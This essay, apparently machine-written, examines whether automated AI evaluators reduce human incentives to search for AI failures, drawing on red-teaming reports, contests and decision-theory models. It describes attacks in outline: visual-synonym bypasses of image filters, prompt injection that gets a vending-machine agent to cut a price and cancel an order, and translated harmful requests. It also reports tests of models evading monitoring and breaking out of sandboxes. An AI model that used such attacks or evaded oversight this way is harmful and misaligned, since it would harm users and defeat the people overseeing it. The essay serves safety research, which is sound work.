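# Do automated evaluators weaken people's incentives to search for AI failures?

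## The question, and the argument behind it

Companies that build AI models test them for failures before and after release. A failure is behaviour that the developer or the public would want to know about and correct. For example, people testing GPT-4o, a model that holds spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

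People search for AI failures because it earns them a wage, a prize, a publication or a reputation in the field. Automated evaluators can now do part of this work at little cost per test. An automated evaluator is software, usually itself an AI model, that tests another model for failures or grades its answers with little human work. The worry is that cheap automated testing reduces the reward for searching by hand, so people search less, and failures that only a person would have noticed stay in the product. Crowding out is the fall in human search effort caused by the availability of automated evaluation.

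### How people search, and what they earn

This work is usually called red teaming, which came to AI from military planning through cybersecurity. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has brought in outsiders to do it since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues describe the process. The company decides which areas worry it most and looks for people who know them. The areas included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and were misinformation and bias for the image model DALL-E 3. The company then chooses which version of the model to give the testers. Testing a version without safeguards shows the worst the system can do, while testing the finished product shows what users will encounter.

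The testers write prompts, read the responses and change their approach. Some choose what to test, and others work through a set list of dangers. They record each finding as a prompt with its response, a category, a risk rating and a note explaining the rating. Testers working this way found that DALL-E's defences against sexual images could be bypassed with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones.

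Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, sort these people by how organisations engage and pay them. They count hired experts, contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. With bounty hunters and academics added, the picture is roughly this:

| Searcher | Reward | Does the reward depend on finding a failure? |
|---|---|---|
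| Developer's own staff | Salary | Not directly |
| Hired experts, such as doctors or security analysts | Salary or contract fee | Not directly |
| Contractors supplied by outsourcing firms | Pay by the hour or by the task | No, on work delivered |
| Gig workers on platforms such as Prolific | Pay by the task | No, on work delivered |
| Bounty hunters | A bounty or prize | Yes, and normally on being first |
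| Academics | Publication and reputation | Largely |
| Volunteers | Interest, learning | No |

A bounty is a payment for a valid finding, and normally only the first person to report the failure gets it. A contractor is paid by the hour, even if someone else has already found the same failure. If an automated evaluator finds failures first, bounty hunters may decide to search less because they are less likely to be paid, and contractors may search less because firms buy fewer of their hours.

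Testing also has rewards besides pay. Outside testers often have research or business interests of their own, and Ahmad and colleagues raise the fairness concern that early access to an unreleased model gives them a head start. But the work can harm testers psychologically, because they have to think like attackers and read a lot of disturbing material.

### How laboratories divide the work

The simplest automated evaluator is a fixed list of prompts and a program that grades the answers. People often supply the list. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers with open instructions found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A language model writes the image requests that DALL-E 3 receives, and a grader built on GPT-4 checked whether that model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it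 into something acceptable. OpenAI could rerun the test quickly and cheaply on later versions.

Other evaluators carry out attacks themselves. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that sends an attack, reads the response and revises, much as a human tester does. It specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the target model will read while it works for someone else. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play. The attacker earned reward for every valid failure it caused, and the defending models earned reward for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side's progress made the other's task harder. In one trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red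 because human exercises take too long and yield too few attacks to train on, but that it will also continue human and third-party testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, gives a sense of how much of this testing is automated. OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its rules forbid) from earlier rounds, tried systematic variations on them, and ran automated searches for new ones. The searches found additional jailbreaks, and OpenAI put mitigations in place for them. One measured portion of this automated work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for nearly 23 years, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Four private red-teaming firms also looked for jailbreaks, using both people and automated methods, and reported none that met OpenAI's criteria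 for severity. Other outside specialists tested for particular dangers. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards, the security laboratory Irregular tested hacking ability, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied how easily the model could evade monitoring.

These parties had access to different information. Much of OpenAI's internal testing drew on the model's private reasoning and the company's confidential safeguard policies. The four firms could see which layer of the defences had blocked an attempt. Many independent searchers are ordinary product users, who see none of this.

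Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar mix of human and automated testing. Its June 2026 system card covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty for prompt injection, informal reports from pilot users and an "automated behavioral audit". In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on the automated audit. Outsiders still test its models before release. The UK institute, Frontier Design and the research group METR tested the November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), while Anthropic itself ran more than 1,800 scenarios to see whether Mythos would break out of a deliberately weakened enclosure.

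Independent red-teamers also have a place in this system, partly because they supply attacks for automated evaluations. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs an open arena with more than 23,000 red-teamers and builds benchmarks from the attack techniques used there. OpenAI's results for Astra include one such benchmark, made up of 1,810 attacks selected from the early 2026 arenas. Winners receive a prize once for an attack that can be reused against every later model.

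### Four roles for the machine

Talk of "automation" hides the fact that the same software can stand in quite different relations to a searcher.

An automated evaluator can be an *adviser*, which reports before a person looks. OpenAI says that when its staff use Astra internally, a monitoring system tracks the model's reasoning and actions and pages a human who can stop the work. The person on call knows whether there was an alert before looking, and the absence of one may be a reason not to look at all.

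An automated evaluator can be a *rival* that may find the failure before a person does. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack the same scenarios as human red-teamers, and it succeeded in far more of them. That comparison didn't affect anyone's pay, but it would have in a bounty programme.

An automated evaluator can be a tool that people use in their own search for failures. The four private firms that tested Astra, for example, used automated methods to extend their experts' work.

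An automated evaluator can also be a *judge*, which checks what searchers submit. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in the Astra card, credits an attack only if it captures a secret code from the target and an AI judge confirms that it exploited the intended weakness and took no shortcut. A model makes the submissions in ExploitGym, but a bounty programme could require the same kind of check before paying a human finder.

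The roles matter because each one touches a different part of the searcher's calculation. Take a bounty hunter deciding whether to spend a week on a model. Her expected private return, meaning what the search earns her after costs, is roughly

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *a* × *R* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that she finds a failure, *m* the chance that someone or something has reported it before her, *a* the chance that the programme accepts her submission, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of her week. A clean result from an adviser lowers her estimate of *p*. A rival raises *m*. A tool raises *p* or lowers *c*, so it makes searching more attractive. A judge changes *a*, upwards if it recognises good findings that a tired human reviewer would have missed and downwards if it throws out unusual ones. The label belongs to the relation and not to the software: GPT-Red is a tool for the OpenAI employee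 who runs it and a rival for an outsider hunting the same prompt injections.

### The argument

Put as premises, the case for worry runs as follows.

1. Machines find failures that people would have been rewarded for finding.
2. This lowers the return to human search.
3. People respond by searching less, and not by searching elsewhere.
4. What they stop finding, the machine does not find either.

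Conclusion: people and machines together find fewer important failures.

The first and last premises are that the machine finds failures that people find and that it misses failures that people find. Both can be true if there are two kinds of failure. Systematic testing can find pattern failures, which are of a known type. Only someone who knows the setting in which people use the system can recognize a contextual failure. Zhang and colleagues point to an example from content moderation, where Facebook's automated systems failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. The argument depends on a searcher looking for both kinds in the same working week, with the rewards for easy findings justifying the time in which the hard ones turn up.

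Suppose a bounty hunter finds ten failures in a normal month, eight pattern failures and two contextual ones, and earns $500 for each. She needs $3,000 a month to stay in the trade. If an automated evaluator reports the eight pattern failures before she can, her income drops from $5,000 to $1,000 and she takes another job. Premises 1 to 3 cover the example up to this point, where one person has stopped searching. If the evaluator also finds the two contextual failures, the developer still learns of all ten, at lower cost, and only the bounty hunter is worse off. The developer learns of fewer failures only if the evaluator misses those two. Premise 4 is that it does miss them, and the argument needs this premise to reach a conclusion about safety as well as effort.

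Premise 4 also needs a quantity. Suppose the machine misses her two contextual failures but reports five pattern failures that nobody had found before. The monthly total rises from ten to thirteen, but the public could still be worse off if the two missed failures would have done more harm than the other five. The conclusion therefore has to be about *important* failures, not just the number found.

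The argument depends heavily on premise 3. If the bounty hunter in the same example stays, gives up on pattern failures, spends the whole month on contextual ones and finds six, she makes her $3,000 and the developer hears of fourteen failures. Many builders of automated evaluators hope for this outcome. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, which presents a system that attacks chatbots in plain conversation, describes a division of labour in which automation stress-tests the known risks at scale and human testers explore new ones. Ahmad and colleagues likewise expect automated methods to help direct human time to where it is most valuable. Zhang and colleagues are less confident that the freed effort will move elsewhere rather than disappear. They recall that when social media companies automated moderation to cut costs, the remaining human moderators came under pressure to work faster, often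 without more support, and many left.

Premise 2 is complicated to test. Ahmad and colleagues observe that as models improve, breaking them takes more effort and judging their answers takes more knowledge. This makes searching harder, which raises *c* in the formula, whether or not people are competing with a machine. A drop in human searching would therefore not by itself show crowding out, because people may be searching less only because the work has become harder.

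The market may not repair any damage, even if important contextual failures go unfound and higher bounties could draw searchers back. The private return to a search is usually lower than its social return, which is what the search is worth to everyone. When a developer corrects a failure, every user benefits, and the finding can become a permanent test for later models, as it did with DALL-E 3, but the finder is paid only once. A careful search that finds nothing is also useful because it shows the developer where the model holds up, but a bounty pays nothing for it.

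The reward for finding a failure can also exceed the public benefit. A new jailbreak may build its discoverer's reputation while giving attackers a working technique, which Ahmad and colleagues list among the risks of red teaming. Similarly, if two bounty hunters would find the same failure a day apart, the faster one collects the full bounty even though the public gains only a day, and the slower one's work adds almost nothing. If an automated evaluator drives the slower hunter out, the public loses very little.

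## Whether machines and people find the same failures

Premise 1 of the argument is that machines find failures that people would have found, and premise 4 is that machines miss others. Both concern how much two sources of information overlap, which economists have precise terms to describe.

### Substitutes and complements

Think of a test report as a *signal*, meaning any piece of information that correlates with a fact someone cares about. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a signal is worth whatever it adds, on average, to the quality of her decision. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, write the expected payoff of deciding with signal *A* as

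V(*A*) = E[ max over *d* of E[ *u*(*d*, *e*) | *A* ] ]

where *e* is the true state of the world, *d* a decision and *u* the payoff. For each report that might arrive, she takes the decision with the highest expected payoff, and V averages over the reports. Let V(0) be her expected payoff with no report at all. Then *A* and *B* are substitutes if

V(*A* and *B*) − V(*A*) ≤ V(*B*) − V(0)

so that *B* adds no more for someone who already has *A* than for someone who has nothing. They are complements if the inequality runs the other way.

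Coin tosses can illustrate the two pure cases. Suppose you earn a point for guessing a toss correctly, and *A* and *B* both report the result. Seeing either report raises your expected score by half a point, and seeing the other adds nothing. If instead *A* and *B* are the results of two separate tosses, and you earn the point for guessing whether they match, knowing one result doesn't help because the chance of a match is still one half, but knowing both gives you the answer.

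Most real reports are partly substitutes and partly complements. Chen and Waggoner construct a case in which two reports each fully answer the same question and each supply half of the answer to a second question. If the first question pays two points and the second pays one, whichever report arrives first adds one point and the next adds half a point, so they are substitutes. If the payoffs are swapped, the first report to arrive adds half a point and the next adds one point, so they are complements. The same two reports can therefore be substitutes or complements, depending on which question matters more to the decision maker.

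Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, use a more demanding definition, under which the relation has to hold in every decision problem. Chen and Waggoner looked for non-trivial signals that are substitutes in every problem, and their results are largely negative. So there is probably no general answer to whether people and machines are substitutes as testers. It depends on which failures matter and how much. (The same property also affects when traders in a prediction market reveal what they know.)

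If we count only the distinct failures found, and the machine neither helps nor hinders people's search, then machines and people can't be complements. After the machine has run, a person adds only the failures it missed, which can't be more than she would have found alone. They can be complements only if the machine helps her search or if there are failures that neither can recognise alone. For example, an automated evaluator might report that a chatbot's advice about a medicine changes when the question is asked in a certain form, and a nurse might know that her patients always ask it in that form, but neither fact is alarming without the other.

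"Substitute" here means something much weaker than "replacement". Two searchers count as substitutes even if the failures they find overlap only slightly, so losing either one could still be a disaster.

### Contests between automated and manual attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses data from Crucible, a free practice site run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. In most of the site's language-model challenges, the user tries to extract a secret hidden behind a model. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 such challenges. The researchers classified sessions as automated or manual, first by the volume and rhythm of the requests and then by the judgement of two AI models. They recorded whether each user eventually solved each challenge they attempted.

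Users who automated any of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On two of the less popular challenges, nobody succeeded by hand, while about half of those who automated did. Mulla and colleagues say that only 5.2% of users automated, but that figure matches 347 out of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs, so the share of users who automated could be different.

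When people succeeded, they were faster than automation, with a median solution time of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. (The paper reports a 5.2-fold difference, but those medians give nearly eight.) Mulla and colleagues credit human intuition on tasks that call for creative reasoning, but also warn about selection, since somebody who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program for it. Manual solutions were also faster on one challenge that they class as systematic exploration, where automation should have an advantage, taking 3.9 minutes compared with 25.8 for automated ones.

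This supports premise 1 less than the headline suggests, because "automated" here means a person using a program. In 187 of the 347 automated cases the same user also worked by hand, and in the other 160 a person had still decided to write or run the program. The study therefore compares people who used a machine as a tool, in the previous section's sense, with people who didn't. The people who wrote programs may also have been better at the task to begin with.

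Automated sessions also averaged far more attempts than manual ones (472.5 versus 8.0). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one. Success within hundreds of attempts and success within a handful differ in a similar way. The 22-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much better a machine is than a person at thinking of attacks, though this may not matter to a developer, since the extra attempts cost little and the failures are real.

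That result also comes from old models. Tests of machines working alone soon followed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a 2025 set of 70 challenges. The best models solved up to 61% of them without a human operator and worked thousands of times more efficiently than people on the difficult ones. OpenAI's more recent GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than human red-teamers did. Premise 1 now seems to hold for failures that somebody has specified in advance.

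Ordinary software security provides better evidence of the overlap. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI agents the same task. The best agent submitted nine valid findings and outscored nine of the ten people. It was good at working through the network systematically and in parallel, but it was worse at tasks that needed a graphical interface and raised more false alarms than people did.

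The ten people together found 49 different weaknesses, though. Most of the people found the same two, and most of the other weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. An agent can therefore beat nearly every individual and still be a poor replacement for the group. The agents ran on 2025 models. Newer models would probably score higher, but a higher score alone would not show that they had found the same weaknesses as the ten people.

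Averages also hide how much people differ in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 in which people attacked AI systems. Among the 217 players who solved at least one task, about 98% solved the easiest and 34% solved the hardest. Of the 93 who solved fewer than ten of the eleven tasks, only one solved the hardest. If automation drives out people who solve only the easy tasks, a machine can probably cover for them. It might not be able to cover for the strongest third, and a count of the remaining searchers would not show which group had left.

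### Harms that nobody put on the list

The organisers of each of these contests chose the target beforehand. Gaikwad (2026) centres his objection on this in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a reply to the studies in which automation wins. A safety benchmark fixes a list of harms, attacks and settings in advance, and the score measures how thoroughly an attacker searches that list. He accepts that machines search it better than people do. But no attacker loses points for overlooking a harm that isn't on the list, so the score can't show whether people are still needed.

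He argues that the list reflects the people who wrote it, who today mostly work in English and have American and British law in mind, so tests built from it rarely turn up harms they left out. He also argues that a machine that searches the list harder won't find the missing entries, because noticing them usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

Gaikwad cites a precedent from cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged a system by the strength of its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and the abuse of human procedures, and almost none from breaking the mathematics. The mathematical tests had been correct but had not examined the weaknesses that led to most of the fraud. People from other backgrounds later found whole classes of attack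 that better mathematical testing had not.

Gaikwad acknowledges that developers learn about missing harms after release and add them to the list. But he says the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so harms to people whom that news doesn't cover may never be added.

He also says he would be proved wrong if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. The same would be true if the harms that English tests miss were spread at random across languages and countries.

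He tested the claim about languages with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using translation software to put them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave all the versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and another AI model graded the answers. None of the 75 English requests produced an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 translated requests (9.3%) did.

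Gaikwad reports a probability of about 1 in 770 that chance alone would produce such a gap. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages, and a request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too. A fairer check compares each request with its English original, one language at a time. In Tagalog, the weakest case, five requests got an unsafe answer only in translation. If language made no difference, the probability that all five would do so in translation rather than in English would be 1 in 32. For the eight such requests in Swahili, it would be 1 in 256. The gap is therefore probably real, although nobody who speaks the languages checked the grading, and some of the "unsafe" answers may be mistakes by the translator or the grader.

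The experiment is weaker as evidence for premise 4. It changed the language but kept the same list of harms, so it shows that English tests overstate this model's safety but doesn't reveal any harm missing from the list. It also had no human testers to compare with the machine. The probe was itself automated. After a person thought of trying Swahili, software ran the test in about two hours on one laptop. Gaikwad also cites an automated method that found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English ones, but that comparison changes the length of the conversation as well as the language.

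This suggests a better way to distinguish pattern failures from contextual ones. A pattern failure is one that somebody has described well enough for a program to test for it. A contextual failure is one that nobody has described yet, or that software can't recognise even from a description because recognising it takes knowledge of a particular community. Many contextual failures become pattern failures as soon as someone reports them, but others probably stay contextual for a long time. Zhang and colleagues argue that judgements about misinformation and bias depend on local norms and institutions, and note that content moderators take time to build knowledge of, say, terrorist material.

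When people and machines can find the same failures, they complement each other, because the person chooses where to look and the machine searches there. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that the person's choice still matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only the instructions that people might write for it, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. The wording changed how often the attacks succeeded, with more success when the instructions included examples and less when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions chooses what an automated exercise covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a human team's membership and instructions also affect which risks it covers.

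One of their results conflicts with Gaikwad's argument, though, because instructions that named only a broad area of harm did better than moderately specific ones. An attacker with a broad brief can still find failures, and Gaikwad's third step fits machines that work from a fixed list better than those with a broad brief. Still, people wrote the taxonomy of harms used in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that a machine can notice a missing category.

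### Whether different models share blind spots

A developer might try to replace outside people with several automated evaluators from different companies. This works only if the models miss different failures.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that progress may not make models' errors more diverse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found higher agreement in a specialised field, where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

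*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these studies involved searching for AI failures, and agreement on a wrong answer is an imperfect proxy for a shared blind spot. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure is based only on cases in which both models were wrong, so it excludes those in which one model would have caught the other's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a developer needs. It reports how often two models gave the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them was wrong.

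How the developer combines the reports also matters. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But a search for failures needs only one correct report, and at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen people guessing blindly on four-option questions would do about as well, and somebody who knows Colombian law still has to pick out the right answer.

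Shared errors do the most harm when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An evaluator that shares a misconception with the model it tests will pass the failure, and even an evaluator from another company may pass it. This supports premise 4 without relying on foreign languages or missing categories. The finding doesn't prove that people would catch those failures, but people's errors are at least less alike.

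### An illustration with 100 failures

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model has 100 failures, of which 80 are pattern failures and 20 are contextual. The machine finds 90% of the pattern failures and 5% of the contextual ones. People find 50% of the pattern failures and 40% of the contextual ones. Within each kind, the machine and people find failures independently. In the last column, a contextual failure counts ten times as much as a pattern failure.

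| Who searches | Pattern failures found | Contextual failures found | Total found | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40 | 8 | 48 | 120 |
| Machine alone | 72 | 1 | 73 | 82 |
| Both | 76 | 8.6 | 84.6 | 162 |

In the last row, both parties miss 5% of the pattern failures (10% × 50%) and 57% of the contextual ones (95% × 60%).

Suppose people stop searching once the machine is introduced. The value of the failures found falls from 120 to 82, whereas it would have risen to 162 if people had kept searching. The number of contextual failures found falls from 8 to 1. Anyone who only counts failures will still report an improvement, because the total number found rises from 48 to 73.

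People and the machine are substitutes here by Chen and Waggoner's definition, because the people's work is worth less with the machine (162 − 82 = 80) than without it (120). But the machine alone would miss nearly half of what the two can find together.

The drop from 120 to 82 depends on counting a contextual failure as ten times as important as a pattern failure. The machine alone is worth more than people alone unless a contextual failure matters at least 4.6 times as much as a pattern failure. Independence matters less, because even if the machine had found every pattern failure that people find, and people had found the machine's one contextual failure, the two together would still be worth 152.

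The most important figure is the 5% of contextual failures that the machine is assumed to find, and none of the studies above measures it. If the machine found 80% of them, people would add 20 failures instead of 80. A person can raise that percentage by telling the machine which languages or settings to test, even if she finds no failures herself.

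## When a machine's verdict makes further checking not worth its cost

In that illustration, value fell because people stopped searching once the machine arrived. They might stop because they are lazy or trust machines too much. But *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational person advised by a machine may stop too, and that her decisions can get worse as a result.

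### Belief, advice, investigation, action

Take a reviewer who has to decide whether her company releases an AI system. She goes through four steps.

1. She starts with a belief, which is a probability for each state the system might be in, such as "no flaw" or "severe flaw".
2. The machine reports. She knows how often it errs in each state, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule.
3. She decides how much to investigate for herself, if at all.
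4. She takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given what she now believes.

In the third step, she can buy any investigation she likes, and the price rises with the amount of uncertainty it removes. Chen and colleagues mostly measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ *q*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is the probability she gives to state *x*. H is zero when she is certain and highest when all states seem equally likely. An investigation costs H before it, minus the average H after it, multiplied by a price per unit.

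*Gross value* is the expected payoff of the decision-maker's final action, which measures the quality of her decision. *Net value* is gross value minus the cost of investigating. She maximises net value, but Chen and colleagues judge the outcome by gross value because she bears the effort of investigating privately and the people who evaluate decisions often can't see it.

### A release review with three possible states

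The paper's main example is about a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The same example can describe a release review, with every number unchanged. The system under review has no flaw, a minor flaw or a severe flaw. Releasing it always has a payoff of 0. Holding it back has a payoff of 3 if the flaw is severe, 1 if it is minor and −3 if there is none. Each unit of entropy reduction from checking subtracts 1 from the payoff.

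| State | Probability | Payoff from holding | Chance she holds, without the machine | Chance she holds, with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0.6 | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Minor flaw | 0.3 | 1 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Severe flaw | 0.1 | 3 | 85.6% | 100% |

If she knew only these probabilities, holding the system would yield −1.2 on average, so she would release it. Without a machine, she does better by investigating first. She then catches most severe flaws and almost half of the minor ones, and rarely holds a sound system. The gross value of investigating is 0.364, which is 0.133 from minor flaws plus 0.257 from severe ones, minus 0.026 for sound systems held by mistake. Subtracting the investigation's cost of 0.244 gives a net value of 0.120.

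Now suppose she has a machine that detects every severe flaw and nothing else. One time in ten it raises an alarm, and she holds the system without investigating further. The other nine times it returns a clean result, which rules out a severe flaw and leaves a one-third chance of a minor flaw and a two-thirds chance of none. Finding out which is true would be worth 1/3 to her, because she would gain 1 in a third of the cases. But finding out for certain would cost 0.637, and no smaller investigation would be worth its cost either, so she releases the system without checking further.

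Gross value falls from 0.364 to 0.300, a loss of 17.6%. Net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because she no longer spends anything on checking. She catches the severe flaws she used to miss, but every minor flaw now reaches the public. Before, the chance of a severe flaw made it worthwhile to investigate, and investigating also turned up minor flaws. Similarly, the bounty hunter's easy findings paid for the weeks in which she found the hard ones.

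The machine can lower gross value even if she doesn't stop checking completely. If the cost of investigating were a fifth lower, then under the same formulas she would check a little after a clean result, but gross value would still be lower with the machine (about 0.36) than without it (about 0.43).

In this example, the machine finds the worst flaws and the person misses the small ones, whereas the usual worry about AI testing is closer to the reverse. In a variant that is not in the paper, the machine detects every minor flaw and no severe ones. After a clean result, the chance of a severe flaw is one in seven, and the reviewer still investigates. Gross value rises from 0.364 to 0.500, but she catches only 70% of severe flaws, down from 86%. Severe flaws are slightly more likely in the systems she still has to check, but the chance of any flaw has fallen from 40% to 14%, so she investigates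 less. Decisions improve on average while more severe flaws get through, as premise 4 describes.

### When advice can lower the quality of decisions

A graph of gross value against the reviewer's belief when she starts investigating can show, in general, when advice does harm. Advice replaces her one starting belief with several possible ones, which must average out to the original. In the release review, she starts out believing there is a 10% chance of a severe flaw. The machine raises this to 100% one time in ten and lowers it to zero nine times in ten, so the average is still 10%.

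Gross value is 3 at the first of those beliefs and 0 at the second, so its average after the advice is 0.3. On the graph, this average is the height, at the original belief, of the straight line between the two points. The graph itself is higher there, at 0.364. Chen and colleagues prove that if the graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, then no advice can lower average decision quality from any starting belief. They also prove that if the graph isn't convex, there is some starting belief at which a machine with only two possible reports lowers average decision quality.

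If the reviewer couldn't investigate, the graph would always be convex, and free information could never make her decisions worse on average. The harm comes entirely from how that information changes her own checking.

With only two possible states, the graph is convex regardless of the payoffs or the number of actions she can choose from. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) had already proved this for a simpler case with two actions in *Human and Machine*. The graph is convex because two states leave only one thing to be unsure about. Her own investigation would end at one of two levels of confidence, one for each verdict. She stops early only if the machine has already made her at least as confident as her own investigation would have.

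With three states, that guarantee fails. If the reviewer does her own checking, she is 77% sure that a system has no flaw when she releases it. After a clean result from the machine, she releases it when she is only 67% sure. Because the machine has removed one kind of doubt, she no longer has a reason to reduce the other kind.

Adding a third state doesn't always cause harm, though. Boyacı and colleagues found that advice still improved accuracy in a symmetrical setting with three states. Chen and colleagues proved the same for any task of sorting cases into three categories, as long as the effort of checking is measured by entropy and each correct label earns its own fixed reward.

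### What the two-state guarantee leaves out

Even in the safe case, an average can hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. *Human and Machine* has a result on this that applies easily to release decisions. Suppose half of all systems are flawed, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and reducing entropy by one unit again subtracts 1 from the reviewer's payoff. On her own, she investigates until she is 73% sure that the system is flawed or 73% sure that it is sound. She approves a flawed system in 13.4% of all cases and rejects a sound one in another 13.4%.

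Now a machine catches two thirds of the flawed systems and never flags a sound one. After a clean result, the chance that the system is sound is 75%, which is higher than her own checking would have given her, so she approves it without checking. Her overall accuracy rises from 73% to 83%, as the theorem implies, and she never rejects a sound system. But she also approves a flawed system more often, in 16.7% of cases instead of 13.4%.

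If a wrong approval were worse than a wrong rejection and she accounted for that, she would demand more confidence before approving, and the guarantee would then apply to those payoffs. The problem arises when she treats the two mistakes as equally bad but the public doesn't.

Advice can also make people work harder. Suppose 80% of systems are flawed. The reviewer would reject each one unexamined, because it is too unlikely to be sound to justify checking. If a machine catches three quarters of the flawed ones, a clean result raises the chance that a system is sound from 20% to 50%. That is uncertain enough for her to investigate. According to *Human and Machine*, advice raises effort in this way when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure. So theory alone doesn't settle whether advice raises or lowers effort, and experiments have to measure it.

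### More informative advice, and clearer advice

Chen and colleagues show that a better machine can make things worse before it makes them better. In the earlier review with three states, the machine might work on only some systems, with the reviewer able to see when it hasn't worked. Gross value then falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300 as the share of systems on which the machine works rises from none to all.

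As the machine improves further, it identifies the state exactly, minor flaws included, on a growing share of systems. Gross value climbs from 0.300 to 0.600, the most that anyone could achieve, and passes 0.364 again once the machine identifies the state exactly about 21% of the time. Every step on this path gives the reviewer strictly more information than the one before. By the theorem, such a path exists whenever some harmful advice exists. Improvements to a machine need not follow such a path, and a developer who goes straight to a very good machine skips the dip.

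Making the report easier to understand may not help either. In an extension, the reviewer must spend effort interpreting the machine's report before deciding whether to investigate. In one numerical case, gross value is 3.71 without the report and 3.47 when interpreting it takes no effort. Gross value is lowest, at 3.45, when interpretation takes moderate effort, because she reads just enough of the report to be discouraged from investigating herself. When interpretation takes enough effort, she ignores the report and investigates as before, so gross value returns to 3.71.

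Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone evaluating an AI adviser record how much follow-up testing, searching and verification people do, as well as what they finally decide.

### Attention that moves to the low-stakes category

Advice can also redirect checking without ending it. In the paper's second example, someone sorts cases into four categories, one of which is routine. Correctly labelling a routine case is worth 5, and correctly labelling any other case is worth 30. At the start, 62% of cases are routine and the rest are split evenly among the other three categories. Investigation is expensive, at 100 per unit of entropy.

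Without advice, she never uses the routine label, because guessing one of the serious categories earns 3.8 on average (a 12.7% chance of 30), while guessing "routine" earns 3.1. She uses all her checking to tell the three serious categories apart.

A machine now divides the cases into two groups. The larger group contains four fifths of the cases, and the share of routine cases in it rises to 70%. In this group, guessing "routine" now earns 3.5, while guessing a serious category earns 3. She labels 85% of the group as routine and spends much less on distinguishing the serious cases. Across both groups, spending on investigation falls from 0.402 to 0.218, so net value rises from 4.19 to 4.35 even though gross value falls from 4.594 to 4.567.

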